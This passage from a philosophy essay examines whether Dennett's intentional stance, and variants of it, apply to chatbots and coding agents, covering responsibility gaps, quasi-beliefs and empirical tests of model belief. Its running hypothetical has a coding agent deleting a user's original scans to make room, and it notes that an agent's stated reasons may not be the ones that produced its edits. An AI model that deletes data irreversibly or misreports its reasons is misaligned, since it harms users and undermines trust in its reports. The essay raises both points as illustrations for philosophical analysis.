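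From the design stance, she can use what she knows about how its makers set it up. If they made it stop and report after three failed attempts to read an image, she can predict that it will. If they didn't, she has little to go on, since nobody wrote a rule about guessing a month from a file date.

If she took the intentional stance, she would reason about the agent as she might about a human assistant. She would assume that it wants the receipts in order and believes file dates are a fair guide to purchase dates, so she would expect it to use those dates and probably mark the nine as guesses. But a human assistant might also have decided by now that nine receipts out of several hundred aren't worth the trouble, or that they would rather go to the cinema. She has to allow for such changes of purpose when predicting what a human assistant will do.

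Taking the AI-stance, she makes the same prediction about the file dates for the same reason, and she rules out any change of purpose. She also concludes that she should not treat the agent's choice as a considered judgement that a guessed month is good enough, because that depends on what the sorting is for and how much accuracy matters to her. In practice, she should leave the method to the agent and state her goals, including those that would go without saying between people.

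The advice is sensible, but it relies on a boundary between means and ends that is hard to draw. Suppose the agent remarks that accountants usually want totals by quarter, and asks whether she really needs them by month. The question can be read as challenging her end, sorting by month, or as proposing a better means to filing her tax return, which was her reason for sorting. Almost any remark about a goal can count as instrumental if we suppose some higher goal behind it. A machine could therefore discuss most of the ends that come up in daily work and still be "silent about ends" in Strasser and Wilby's sense.

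The word "fully" is also too strong. A programmer who took an agent to be fully rational about means would have no reason to check its work, but an agent that can miscount the receipts in a folder needs checking. The AI-stance would have to let people revise the assumption of perfect rationality downward, as Dennett's stance does.

### Testing the objections against Dennett's text

Dennett set the threshold for an intentional system far below AGI, and in *Conditions of Personhood* he stresses how "bland" his definition is. If he predicts that a potted ivy will grow round a corner because it "seeks" the light, he has taken the intentional stance towards it, and within very narrow limits the prediction works. Loggers in Maine told him that a young spruce wants to spread its limbs. One can "trick" an apple tree into blossoming in late autumn by lighting a small fire under its branches. He would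 rather count the tree as a very uninteresting intentional system than draw a line above which such interpretations become objectively true. The demanding conditions that worry Strasser and Wilby come from Davidson, and one can use Dennett's stance without accepting them.

Dennett's notion is not completely free of them, though. Dennett argued in 1971 that ascribing beliefs to a system doesn't help us predict its behavior unless we suppose that it also believes what follows from those beliefs. His example is a mouse that can see a cat waiting at one hole and cheese at another. We predict that the mouse will go for the cheese because we assume it can get from "there is a cat on the left" and "if there is a cat on the left, I had better not go left" to the obvious conclusion. Without that assumption, we could not rule out that the mouse would do something stupid, and we could predict nothing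 from the beliefs we ascribed to it.

This is a small version of Davidson's web of attitudes, but Dennett allows gaps in it. If a creature drew a certain kind of inference about some subjects and not others, he would describe its reasoning subject by subject. The more gaps we find, the more cumbersome the predictions become. A machine with uneven rationality is therefore a patchy intentional system, which is close to what Strasser and Wilby want from minimal agency.

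They may use "full-fledged" intentional stance to mean only the attitude we take towards other adults. If so, they are right that an AI partner does not merit it, but Dennett never said that it did. He denied that our attitude to the chess computer is precisely the one we adopt towards a creature we consider conscious and rational.

The objection about blame raises an issue that Dennett had discussed at length. The philosopher Norman Malcolm had argued that a complete neurophysiological account of human behaviour would refute explanations by purpose, which would seem to leave nobody responsible for anything. In his reply, *Mechanism and Responsibility* (1973), Dennett had to explain how explaining people's behaviour by their beliefs and desires is related to holding them responsible. He used the philosopher Peter Strawson's contrast between taking part in a human relationship with someone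 and taking a wholly "objective" attitude towards them. You may fight or even negotiate with someone you regard objectively, but you cannot quarrel or reason with them.

In Dennett's view, Strawson had treated two choices as one. The first is to explain a system by its beliefs and desires, which involves no moral commitment. A hunter who stalks a tiger by working out what he would do in its place has taken the intentional stance towards it, and he can shoot it without contradicting himself. It is also not monstrous to dismantle a chess computer, "or even the robot with whom one has long conversations". The second is to treat the system as a member of the moral community. Dennett called this the personal stance, which presupposes the intentional stance and adds moral commitment to it.

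*Conditions of Personhood* sets out what it takes to be a person in this moral sense. A person must be a rational system that we can interpret by attributing beliefs and desires to it, and must be able to have beliefs and desires about the beliefs and desires of others. A person must also be able to communicate verbally and be conscious in a special way that involves self-awareness. Dennett thinks we cannot hold a creature responsible in a matter if it cannot listen to reason about it. Only someone who takes part in giving reasons can be open to persuasion, and only someone who is aware of what they are doing can say why they are doing it.

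Taking the intentional stance toward a machine therefore does not by itself make the machine blameworthy, and Strasser and Wilby do not claim that Dennett thought it did. People who infer that an agent is responsible because it acts intentionally may disagree, but rejecting that inference would be simpler than giving up the stance. We already explain a toddler's actions by what the toddler wants, without holding the toddler fully responsible.

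Dennett agreed with them that a machine works only within a limited domain. His chess computer could not play draughts or bridge, and given input from those games it would be "as non-rational and unresponsive as any stone". But he thought that every finite mechanism has such limits, and he used a digger wasp as an example. The wasp drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of her burrow, goes in to inspect the burrow, comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. Once, this happened forty times. An engineer could design a wasp that coped with this trick and others, but some further situation would always expose its rigid mechanism. Dennett drew the same conclusion about people, whose mechanisms differ only in being far more versatile.

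If every intentional system has such limits, having them does not rule a machine out as an intentional system. Strasser and Wilby can answer that the difference in degree matters in practice. People are rational across a wide range of situations and we know their limits well, so we seldom need to ask where a person's rationality ends, but we do need to ask this about a robot built for one task.

That contrast has blurred since they wrote. The agent that sorts receipts can also translate a letter or explain a tax rule, and nobody designed it for receipts in particular. Some of its failures, like the miscounted folder, occur in the middle of tasks it otherwise does well. A partner still needs to know where the agent will fail, but knowing what its makers built it for no longer helps much.

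### A new stance, or the old one with fixed ends?

The chess example raises a doubt about whether the AI-stance is new. The player takes the computer's goals as settled before working out its best move, and doesn't consider that the computer might come to think winning is pointless. This already looks like the AI-stance, because the player fully credits the computer with the ability to find means to its goals but not with the ability to reconsider them.

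Dennett's account already covers systems of this kind. In *Conditions of Personhood* he adopts the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's idea that persons differ from other creatures in wanting to have some desires and not others. A smoker, for example, may want a cigarette and also want to be free of that want. Frankfurt uses the term "wanton" for a creature that has desires but no wishes about which of them should move it to act. He counts animals and small children as wantons, and Dennett could think of no plausible counterexample. So Dennett treats reflection on ends as a requirement for being a person, but not for being an intentional system. An AI partner, as Strasser and Wilby describe it, fits Frankfurt's definition of a wanton, and its desires were chosen by other people.

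Strasser and Wilby's proposal does add a rule for finding the machine's goals. Dennett's rules for interpreting people start from desires such as food and comfort, so a programmer who applied them without thought to a coding agent would wonder whether it was tired. Under Strasser and Wilby's rule, she would look at what its designers built in and what its users have asked for. Chess needed no such rule because everyone knows the goal. When someone has described a job to an AI partner in three sentences, interpreting the partner may mostly involve finding out which goals it is working towards.

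Still, the rule fits easily inside Dennett's stance. In 1971 Dennett imagined explorers who predict the behaviour of unfamiliar creatures on a distant planet. The explorers assume only the categories of rationality, perception and action. They must work out the creatures' goals from the creatures' own needs and surroundings, without assuming any human inclinations or pleasures. He called this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing". For a machine, the relevant circumstances include its training and its instructions. The AI-stance then looks like the intentional stance with the machine's goals held fixed and guidance on where to find them.

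The best reply on Strasser and Wilby's behalf is that in social life people don't take the intentional stance without also assuming more about the system. They say that people too easily associate the stance with demanding conditions, and that it "opens the door" to ascribing full moral agency without noticing. Dennett partly agreed, granting in *Mechanism and Responsibility* that the step from explaining a system by belief and desire to viewing it as a person might often be "psychologically irresistible", even though the two are logically distinct. A partner that talks gives people many more occasions to take that step than a chess computer does.

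Speech matters here because speakers take on obligations. As Dennett pointed out, someone who asserts something can be asked for evidence that it is true and that their conduct shows they believe it. Communication also depends on trust, since a hearer who did not expect sincerity would have no reason to go along with what a speaker says. When he wrote *Conditions of Personhood*, Dennett thought that instructing a computer in the programming language Fortran was only a weak version of communication, because success did not depend on the machine recognising what the programmer intended. He added that future computers might be different. A programmer who now writes "tidy these up, you know what I mean" is relying on the machine to recognise what they intend.

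Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, adopt the philosopher Robert Brandom's view that to assert something is to accept responsibility for justifying it. For example, a two-year-old who announces that the house is on fire, without understanding that this is a reason to leave, cannot really mean it. Sparrow and Flenady argue that a machine cannot take responsibility for what it says, because nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. They conclude that its statements give us reasons for belief only where some person accepts responsibility for them. Suppose the agent reports, "I have checked every receipt." If the programmer takes this as she would from a colleague, she assumes that someone has vouched for the work. On Sparrow and Flenady's view, nobody has, unless she or the agent's makers accept that responsibility.

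This version of the worry about blame is stronger because it doesn't require a theory that intentional action implies responsibility. The moral assumption comes from the ordinary habit of taking speakers at their word. Even so, the objection is to what people tend to add to the intentional stance, not to the stance itself. The programmer can explain the agent's report by what it believes and wants, and still check the report by counting what is in the folder.

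The AI-stance also seems unlikely to protect her. It encourages her to defer to her AI partner about means, and a report on whether the receipts have been checked concerns means. People may trust a partner's word more readily if they regard it as a flawless expert than if they regard it as a rather limited believer. Experiments are needed to test whether people do make these unwarranted assumptions, and whether thinking about machines differently would stop them from doing so.

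### Sharing out responsibility

Strasser and Wilby also want the AI-stance because they hope it will help with cases where something goes wrong. Philosophers speak of a "responsibility gap" when a machine that learns causes harm and neither its makers nor its users could have foreseen or controlled what it did. Strasser suggests that the machine might bear part of the responsibility. She assumes, without argument, that moral agency comes in degrees and need not involve consciousness. She also thinks that something can be a social agent without being a moral one, as animals can.

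She compares two grounds for dividing responsibility. One is what each party can do in the interaction, such as foresee the consequences, anticipate the other's behaviour and step in. The other is a society's established arrangements for making some people answerable for others, as parents are for their children. Both grounds favour giving an adult the larger share of responsibility for something done with a child, but the two grounds can conflict when a person acts with a machine.

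Strasser illustrates the conflict with a driving lesson. The learner and the instructor drive the car together, and the instructor bears more of the responsibility because she can handle situations that the learner can't. If a driver-assistance system did the instructor's job, it should bear the larger share by the same standard, because it reacts faster and takes in more information. A machine's share would grow the more it surpassed its partner. But existing arrangements treat every machine as a tool, so they either assign all the responsibility to people or leave a gap. Strasser does not say that we should assign responsibility to machines this way now. Society would first have to distinguish machines that are partners from machines that are tools.

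Strasser and Wilby use this to argue for the new stance in *The AI-Stance*. From the design stance, a machine can be responsible only causally, as a worn brake pad is responsible for a crash. From a full intentional stance, they think, we would have to blame and forgive machines, which seems senseless, and punish them, which we have no idea how to do. The AI-stance is supposed to let us assign a machine some moral responsibility within a limited domain and none outside it.

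Strasser raises two difficulties herself. The first is that holding someone responsible normally has consequences, and no sanction matters to a machine that cannot suffer. She suggests liability insurance, which would at least pay for the damage. But a person or a company would have to buy the policy, and a dog owner's insurance does not make the dog responsible for bites. The second is that the machine seems to be a social agent only during the interaction. Afterwards it becomes a tool again, whereas a person who has done wrong remains answerable.

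A more serious problem arises from the AI-stance itself. Suppose the agent deletes the original scans to make room for the sorted copies. This may have been an excellent means to the goal it was given, but it was wrong because keeping the originals mattered more than saving space. To blame the agent morally, we must think that it should have weighed one end against another, and on the AI-stance, it cannot do this. We can still criticise the agent for choosing a means that did not serve its goal, but we criticise a bad chess move in the same way, and such criticism involves no moral responsibility, even within the domain.

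Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, defends the opposite policy of not blaming machines at all. He starts from Strawson's idea that responsibility rests on reactions such as resentment, which respond to the good or ill will that others show us. We withhold these reactions in two kinds of case. A lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own is excused because of the circumstances. A small child is exempt because of the kind of agent it is. We may still correct it, but to help it develop, not because it deserves to suffer. Tollon argues that AI systems are also exempt, so we should take the objective attitude towards them.

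He checks this against three senses of responsibility. We admire or despise people for their character, which depends on what they care about, and he holds that machines care about nothing. We ask people to answer for the quality of their judgement, but he thinks a machine can only give a technical explanation of its output, not justify it. And we hold people to account for how much regard they show others, which requires being able to weigh other people's interests and see a wrong from the victim's side.

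Progress in AI has weakened his argument about judgement the most. A current agent can give reasons for an edit in plain English, and if the programmer points out a flaw in them it will often withdraw the edit. That comes close to the openness to argument that Dennett required, although the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the edit. Such progress does less to weaken the argument from regard, because an agent could write a fluent apology without any concern for the person it had harmed. Sparrow and Flenady make a similar point about remorse. We use a person's face and tone of voice to tell remorse from irritation at being caught, and they argue that machines lack the expressive bodies that would give this distinction any content. They admit that this is controversial, but report that most philosophers who have considered the matter agree, for various reasons, that machines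 cannot be morally responsible.

Oimann and Tollon write in *Responsibility gaps and technology* that debates about responsibility gaps repeat an older dispute over how significant our reactions of blame and resentment are. This helps explain why Strasser and Tollon reach different conclusions about similar machines. Strasser asks who had control over the outcome, and a machine can have a great deal of it, whereas Tollon asks whom it would be fitting to resent, and no amount of control is enough to make a machine a fitting target.

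People can follow Tollon and still talk about what machines believe, even though Dennett identified Strawson's objective attitude with his own design and physical stances. In Dennett's example, a hunter predicts a tiger by what it sees and wants but bears it no grudge. The programmer who finds her scans gone can likewise explain the loss, without resentment, by saying that the agent wanted to free some space and believed that the originals were no longer needed. She can then restore the files from a backup and tell the agent to keep the originals this time.

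## Views that ascribe a single desire or only quasi-beliefs

Strasser and Wilby limit what we may assume about a machine's goals. The philosophers Keith Frankish and David Chalmers apply Dennett's stance to chatbots and limit their assumptions in other ways. Frankish credits a chatbot with millions of beliefs but only one desire. Chalmers credits it with beliefs and desires of a kind, but leaves open whether they are genuine. Both had conversation in mind, but coding agents also do other work.

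### Frankish's chat game

Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, asks whether a chatbot replies to us for a reason, as a person would. He divides theories of belief into deep and shallow ones. On a deep theory, a belief is an internal state of a brain or processor that represents the world and plays a part in reasoning. On a shallow theory, it is a disposition of the whole system, rather like a character trait. Someone who believes that it will rain soon is disposed to act and speak as would be appropriate if it were going to rain, whatever is going on in their head. Frankish counts both Dennett's and Davidson's theories as shallow, although Davidson's requires a much larger web of attitudes.

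Frankish adopts a shallow theory, partly because we ordinarily ascribe beliefs to understand and predict people, without any view about how their brains work. He also wants to give chatbots the benefit of the doubt, and a shallow theory sets no conditions on what is inside them.

Frankish then asks which stance we can use to predict a chatbot's replies. The physical stance is as impractical as it was for the chess computer. The design stance lets us predict that the reply will suit the question, but not what it will be. He compares this to using a chatbot trained on a language you don't know. You could be confident that its answers would be appropriate without knowing what they would be.

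To show what the intentional stance adds, Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 about the novelist Honoré de Balzac. It replied that Balzac had married Ewelina Hańska in 1850, in the Ukrainian town of Berdychiv. When asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, it said he was in Berdychiv. It also said that his bride was there and that the town had emotional significance for him. Frankish then described a woman called Sally who wanted to visit the town where her favourite author, Balzac, was married, and ChatGPT said she should go to Berdychiv. Frankish thinks you could have predicted these answers only by ascribing to ChatGPT the belief that Balzac was married there. We can't predict the exact wording from that belief, but we can't predict a person's exact wording either.

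A sceptic might say that ChatGPT has no beliefs about Balzac and believes only that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a sentence that can be used in good replies. Frankish suspects that this reading and the one that ascribes a belief about Balzac pick out the same patterns in ChatGPT's answers. If so, on a shallow theory they are two ways of describing the same thing. A deep theorist would still want to know which one matches what the system represents.

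Another trial, which Frankish mentions in passing, raises a different difficulty. In that trial, ChatGPT said that Balzac was married in Paris. Anyone who had ascribed to ChatGPT in general the belief that he was married in Berdychiv would have predicted the wrong answer. After seeing the answer, they could have ascribed the Paris belief instead and might have used it to predict the rest of the conversation. The belief we use to predict ChatGPT's answers may therefore belong to a particular conversation rather than to ChatGPT in general.

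Beliefs alone don't explain why people speak, because people also need a desire to inform, warn or persuade someone. Under Dennett's rules, we ascribe to a system the desires it ought to have given its needs, and Frankish asks what need a chatbot could satisfy by informing or warning us. Humans have needs because they must stay alive and reproduce, and they want to communicate because they can't meet those needs without one another's help. A chatbot doesn't have to sustain itself, and its network stays the same however a conversation goes. Frankish concludes that it has no communicative desires, though he is open to strong arguments that it does have them.

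Frankish must then explain why the chatbot says what it does, because the intentional stance works only if it has some reason. He compares it to a chess-playing computer. People play chess for pleasure or for the thrill of competition, but a computer has no such motives. The simplest interpretation is that it wants to play chess and believes that each move it makes is a good one. Frankish suggests that a chatbot similarly wants to play the "chat game".

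In the chat game, a single player receives text from an unknown source and must respond in ways that would count as cooperative in human conversation. Frankish takes the standards for cooperation from the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers should be informative enough, truthful, relevant and clear. Users can change the rules for a session. Asking for a story, for example, suspends the rule about truth. Nobody programmed the rules into the chatbot. Frankish compares it to a network trained to predict moves in the records of millions of human chess games, which might play fairly well but would sometimes make an illegal move. Similarly, a chatbot that makes up a fact has broken the rule about truth.

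On this account, ChatGPT named Berdychiv because it wanted to play the game and believed this was a suitable move. It did not inform Frankish of anything. Chatbots don't assert, advise, warn or apologise, even if their words alarm or comfort readers. Frankish calls them "cognitively rich but conatively bankrupt", meaning they have plenty of beliefs and hardly any desires.

Frankish argues against the view that these systems want to predict words, which one might hold because developers first train them to predict the next word. On that view, he says, we would have to ascribe to them extremely detailed beliefs about sequences of words, and we would predict their behavior no better than from the design stance.

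Frankish considers chatbots far more like chess computers than like an AGI, which he assumes could at least communicate in a genuinely cooperative way. He illustrates the difference with a sentence about Balzac's wedding from Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*. Dennett had used it as an example of an "opinion", a sentence that someone might bet on in a quiz show while knowing very little about what it means. People also reason with such sentences. If you accept that you should avoid monosodium glutamate and that a brand of crackers contains it, you avoid the crackers. Frankish pictures such explicit reasoning as a penthouse that rests on lower floors of simpler abilities, which people share with other animals. Chatbots have the penthouse without the lower floors. He thinks someone who wanted to build an AGI should start at the bottom, with social robots that have needs of their own.

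Strasser and Wilby would withhold the full intentional stance until AGI exists, whereas Frankish applies it to a chatbot from 2023 and reserves only communication for AGI. Frankish says Dennett approved of his approach.

### Can something without needs want to tell you something?

The argument from needs does not by itself rule out a desire to inform. A chess computer has no needs either, yet Frankish ascribes to it a desire to play chess because doing so helps predict its moves. If usefulness can justify that desire, it could also justify a desire to inform. Frankish therefore has to rely on economy. The desire to play the chat game already predicts everything a chatbot writes, so further desires would add nothing. He concedes that we might interpret people in the same way if talking were all they did. We ascribe more desires to people because what they say fits with much else that they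 do.

*Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) raises doubts about whether chatbots have communicative intentions, and these doubts do not depend on whether chatbots have needs. Grice held that a speaker who tells you something intends to change your mind by getting you to recognise that very intention. Developers fine-tune chatbots with a reward model, a program that scores possible responses according to what crowd workers preferred overall. The scores do not reflect what the current user thinks, so it is hard to find in them an intention to change that user's mind. The paper concludes that chatbots may well lack the desires and intentions that normally lie behind speech. It still treats their output as meaningful, partly because common criticisms of what they say would not make sense otherwise.

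However, how a disposition arose does not settle what it is a disposition to do. Natural selection favoured people who communicated well with their neighbours long ago, and people today still want to inform whoever is in front of them. Training on average preferences could likewise produce a chatbot that responds to the individual user. A better test is what the chatbot does when that user misunderstands. If it tries a new explanation, and stops once the user has understood, it is behaving as though it wanted to be understood. Frankish can answer that explaining again is just another good move in the chat game, and as long as the chatbot produces only text, it is hard to see what could prove him wrong.

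### Quasi-beliefs

Chalmers reduces what we commit ourselves to when we ascribe attitudes, and puts no limit on how many desires a system may have. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, he proposes what he calls quasi-interpretivism ("interpretivism" is another name for interpretationism). On this view, a system has a quasi-belief that something is so if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that believes it. The interpretation must make sense of what the system does and help predict what it will do in a wide range of cases. Quasi-desires work the same way.

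Interpretationists offer this same definition as a theory of what belief is. Most philosophers reject the theory because they think believing takes more than behaving in the right way. Chalmers uses the definition only to stipulate what "quasi-belief" means. A stipulation can be unhelpful but not false, so someone who rejects interpretationism can still agree that ChatGPT quasi-believed that Balzac was married in Berdychiv. Chalmers wants to keep most of the benefits of interpretationism without having to defend it.

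The drawback, which Chalmers accepts, is that even simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner with a map of the flat quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape and quasi-desires to cover all of it.

The prefix "quasi-" leaves open whether the system really believes anything. One may object to this, but some purposes don't require an answer. The programmer can expect the coding agent to open the date function without knowing whether it has beliefs or quasi-beliefs. However, Goldstein and Levinstein point out in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that on one important account of harm, we harm someone by frustrating their desires. Anyone who accepts that account and wants to know whether we can harm a chatbot has to find out whether quasi-desires are desires.

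Explanation falls between these cases. One example is the agent that training had merely disposed to edit whichever function an error message mentions. Until a misleading message exposed this disposition, we could say that the agent quasi-believed the fault lay in that function. Quasi-beliefs help summarise a pattern of behaviour that goes well beyond the single edit, but they don't identify what inside the agent produced the behaviour, so they won't satisfy those who follow Davidson.

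DeVita's *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* objects to both interpretationism and Chalmers's weaker version of it. DeVita argues that interpretationism ascribes too much. We can explain a robot vacuum cleaner's route by saying that it wants to find dust, but this doesn't describe anything going on in the machine. Words like "believe" and "know" developed to describe creatures with brains, and philosophers still disagree about what they mean even when applied to those creatures. Chalmers's addition of "quasi" removes the false suggestion that the machine has such mental states, but DeVita thinks the explanations that remain are psychological in name only. A language model might also have rich internal states unlike any human ones, and someone who looked only for quasi-beliefs would miss them.

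One way interpretationists can limit what they ascribe is Dennett's reply about the lectern. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes another, which is to replace pure interpretationism with a supplemented version. Pure interpretationism holds that being interpretable as having a belief is enough for having it, and the supplemented version adds further background conditions. Chalmers's prefix "quasi-" is useful to people who think there are such conditions but disagree about what they are.

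DeVita instead proposes describing language models without psychological words, using what he calls cognitive graphs. In a "K-state", which resembles knowing, a query selects information from what the model has learned and leads to a single answer. A "B-state" resembles believing and adds a degree of certainty between 0 and 1. For example, when asked the colour of the sky, the model might give "blue" and several shades of blue, each with its own probability. In a "D-state", which resembles desiring, the model ranks the possible answers in relation to some goal and gives the highest-ranked one.

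This approach may still depend on intentional interpretation, even though it avoids intentional vocabulary. Whoever draws the graph must decide what the query means and which information is relevant to it, and must know the goal by which the model ranks its answers. The intentional stance was meant to supply these. DeVita leaves it to experimenters to connect the graphs with what happens inside real models, and accepts that the results might fit well with quasi-beliefs.

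### Which entity has the attitudes?

If ChatGPT says in one conversation that Balzac married in Berdychiv and in another that he married in Paris, it is unclear what has either belief. The abstract model, such as GPT-4, is an unlikely candidate because Frankish thinks abstract things can't cause anything. A particular computer isn't a suitable candidate either, because one machine serves many users at once and different machines may handle successive replies in a single conversation.

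Chalmers concludes that we talk to a virtual entity tied to a thread of conversational memory. Each time the user writes, the system passes the conversation so far to whichever machine is free, which continues it. The thread is the series of these steps, each of which receives the record of the one before. Chalmers compares this to the television series *Severance*, in which employees have one set of memories at work and another at home, so that one body seems to house two people. Similarly, one model can support many threads, and the Berdychiv and Paris conversations would be two quasi-believers that disagree.

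Something can run on many machines and still be real. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's example of the shopping cart on Amazon's website. The cart depends on computers around the world, yet customers put things in it and take them out.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks that the lasting conversational partner is an illusion. One reply may come from a data centre in Vancouver and the next from Virginia, and only a written record connects them. Keeling and Street (2026) disagree in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*. They think that the beliefs belong to a character, which exists in the conversation and not in any one machine. Similarly, in *The Princess Bride*, several men in succession are the Dread Pirate Roberts, and the character continues as long as each successor can keep up the part.

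In 2023 the AI researcher Murray Shanahan and colleagues proposed a rival explanation, which describes chatbots as playing roles. An actor who plays a murderer says threatening things without wanting anyone dead. If a chatbot asked to play a strict tax inspector writes that the receipts look suspicious, it seems wrong to conclude that it suspects the programmer of fraud. Its usual helpful manner may also be a role, in which case its everyday answers don't show what it believes either.

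Keeling and Street compare a chatbot to players of the role-playing game Dungeons & Dragons. Roberta plays the Ruthless Queen, and Callum plays a rambling bard who adores her. Callum can predict what the Queen will say from her wish to keep order at court, but he can predict it equally well from Roberta's wish to keep the game going and her beliefs about the Queen. The second explanation needs only two minds instead of four, and it still works when Roberta stops playing to argue about the rules, so the Queen has no mind of her own.

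Keeling and Street deny that a chatbot character has someone like Roberta behind it. Several models may contribute to one conversation, and early evidence suggests that outside conversations between a user and an assistant, chat models behave much like models trained only to predict text, in ways that belief and desire do not help to explain. They also deny that the character is merely the user's invention, like Wilson, the volleyball that the castaway Chuck befriends in the film *Cast Away*. If Chuck's brother joined him on the island, the two men would have no reason to agree about what Wilson thinks, because the ball never does anything that could show them they were wrong. But two users who make the same wrong prediction about a chatbot will both learn from its answer that they were wrong. Keeling and Street conclude that an interpretationist can plausibly say that the character itself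 has beliefs and desires, though they do not argue that interpretationism is true.

Keeling and Street's own test also counts against their view to some extent. If the programmer breaks off the tax-inspector game to say that she has chest pains, a good chatbot will drop the role and tell her to get medical help. The inspector's beliefs don't predict this. They could say that one character, the default assistant, has taken over from another, but an observer who expects the change must already have been ascribing something to whatever is playing the inspector. The role-play account thus explains the inspector's remarks well, but it works less well for the default assistant because it leaves open what the performer believes when it isn't playing a role.

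Goldstein and Lederman have written about this debate from the interpretationist side, and Keeling and Street cite them alongside Dennett for the interpretationist condition on having mental states. *Do LLMs have beliefs*, which recommends Goldstein and Lederman's account, stresses that predictability alone isn't enough to meet the condition. A stopped clock is predictable, but not by treating it as a rational agent. Interpretationists say that whatever meets the condition has beliefs, and Chalmers says it has at least quasi-beliefs, so interpretationists and Chalmers can agree about every prediction while disagreeing about what to call the states.

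### When the system can act

Goldstein and Levinstein find that nearly all theories of belief require some combination of internal representations and dispositions to act, and argue that language models clearly have the first. Their main example is a small model that researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. A second program, given only the model's internal activity, identified whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. The model also played equally well in a quarter of the possible games that the researchers had left out of its training, so it had not simply memorised positions.

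Goldstein and Levinstein's argument weakens Frankish's assumption that a system can more easily count as having beliefs on a shallow theory. They think that whether language models have beliefs may be easier to settle on a deep theory, because researchers can inspect everything inside a model, while its behaviour provides much less evidence than a person's does. But they do not conclude that language models have beliefs, because representations count as beliefs only if they guide action stably, and slightly rewording a question can change a model's behaviour.

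They suggest two replies to this instability. One is that each session creates a separate agent, so the agent playing chess today wants to win and has no interest in the poem a different agent wrote yesterday. These agents are close to Chalmers's threads. The other reply is that a single goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. Playing Frankish's chat game is a goal of this kind.

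Goldstein and Levinstein regard coding agents as striking new evidence, because such agents break a job into parts, write a plan, follow it and change it when something fails. They see three complications. Users set the agent's goals, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and the agent's behaviour results from several sources, including its training and the user's instructions, which may not add up to one coherent set of desires. They leave open whether these agents have beliefs and desires.

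The complication about memory matters less if the attitudes belong to a thread, since an agent can build up beliefs within a long session. If it also writes notes that it reads the next day, the thread may continue. A thread can also lose beliefs. Suppose the software shortens a long session by replacing its beginning with a summary that omits the programmer's request to keep the original scans. The agent may then delete them, and its earlier quasi-belief that she wanted them kept would no longer predict its behavior.

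Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains why acting makes a difference. A simple chatbot can't look inside a pot and report whether it is full of water. Shanahan thinks that words like "belief" were originally used in such situations, where someone finds something out and adjusts what they say and do. He urges caution in applying these words to language models because the models work so differently from people, but he thinks the need for caution gradually lessens as developers add more capabilities. The coding agent can't look into a pot, but it can run a test, discover that a receipt from April has been placed in March, and change the program.

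These abilities also mean that a premise of Frankish's argument does not hold for the coding agent. He specified that the chat game consists only of words, and that the player's moves have no connection with perception or with action outside the game. That was a fair description of ChatGPT in 2023. But when the coding agent runs a test, it takes in something that no one said to it, and when it edits the date function, it changes which folder a receipt ends up in. On Frankish's account, we ascribe a wider range of desires to people because their words are connected with such behaviour, and this reason now applies to the agent to a lesser degree.

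Frankish could enlarge the game so that the player receives a job and must do it cooperatively, using whatever tools are available. The agent would still have only one basic desire, but to predict anything from it, the programmer would have to add that the agent wants the tests to pass and the receipts to end up in the right months. Frankish already allows a chatbot to have further desires as means to playing the game. But once there are many of these, and the programmer relies mostly on them to predict what the agent will do, his view becomes hard to distinguish from the AI-stance, on which a machine pursues the ends that people have given it.

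The two interpretations could lead to different predictions about what the agent does when it asks about American receipts. If the agent is only playing the chat game, it asks because a question is a cooperative thing to write at that point. If it wants to know the answer, it should also try to find out in other ways. It might search the scans for dollar signs or American addresses, ask only if the search fails, and then use the answer to decide how the program reads dates. Searching a folder is not a move in a conversation, so if an agent regularly behaved like this, we would have a reason to say that it really asks questions, which Frankish denied of chatbots.

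However, having tools does not give the agent needs. It will be no worse off if the receipts stay in a heap, and on Frankish's view, this lack of needs would still distinguish it from a colleague who wants to finish the job and go home.

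## How well ascribed beliefs and goals predict current AI systems

On Dennett's view, the programmer may say that the coding agent wants to know where the receipts come from if saying so helps her predict what it will do next. Whether it helps is partly an empirical question. Philosophers have mostly discussed it using single conversations, such as Frankish's exchange with ChatGPT about Balzac, but in 2025 and 2026 researchers ran much larger tests. Some set of beliefs and goals will fit any behaviour after the fact, so a useful test has to infer a belief or goal from part of a model's behaviour and use it to predict the rest.

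### Predicting decisions from a degree of belief

In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested nine language models to see whether a single number between 0 and 1 could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case. They interpret this number as how strongly the model believes something. If the answers were unrelated, no such number would predict them.

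The cases come from medicine, the game Werewolf and social science. In the medical cases, the model reads a patient's profile from a US health survey, such as that of a 70-year-old man of normal weight who reports no diabetes or high blood pressure, and predicts whether the patient has chronic kidney disease. In the Werewolf cases, it reads a transcript of a game in which players with hidden roles try to work out which of them are werewolves, and predicts whether a particular player is one. In the social-science cases, it reads two versions of a survey experiment and predicts whether the first produced a higher average response than the second.

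Each subject had 500 cases, and Smolin and Wilder asked every model 16 questions about each case. Three questions ask how likely something is, for instance as a number or on a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The other 13 ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these leaves the probability threshold for the decision to the model, and the other twelve set one of four thresholds, from 5 to 33.3 per cent, in one of three ways. For a 20 per cent threshold, Smolin and Wilder told the model to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent, told it that missing a sick patient was four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or asked it to accept or decline a bet that wins 4 points if the patient is ill and loses 1 point otherwise. If the probability of disease is p, the bet gains 4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1 points on average, which is positive when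 p is above 20 per cent, so all three instructions call for the same decision.

Their formula links the degree of belief, z, to the probability that the model says yes:

log-odds of yes = α + β × log-odds of z

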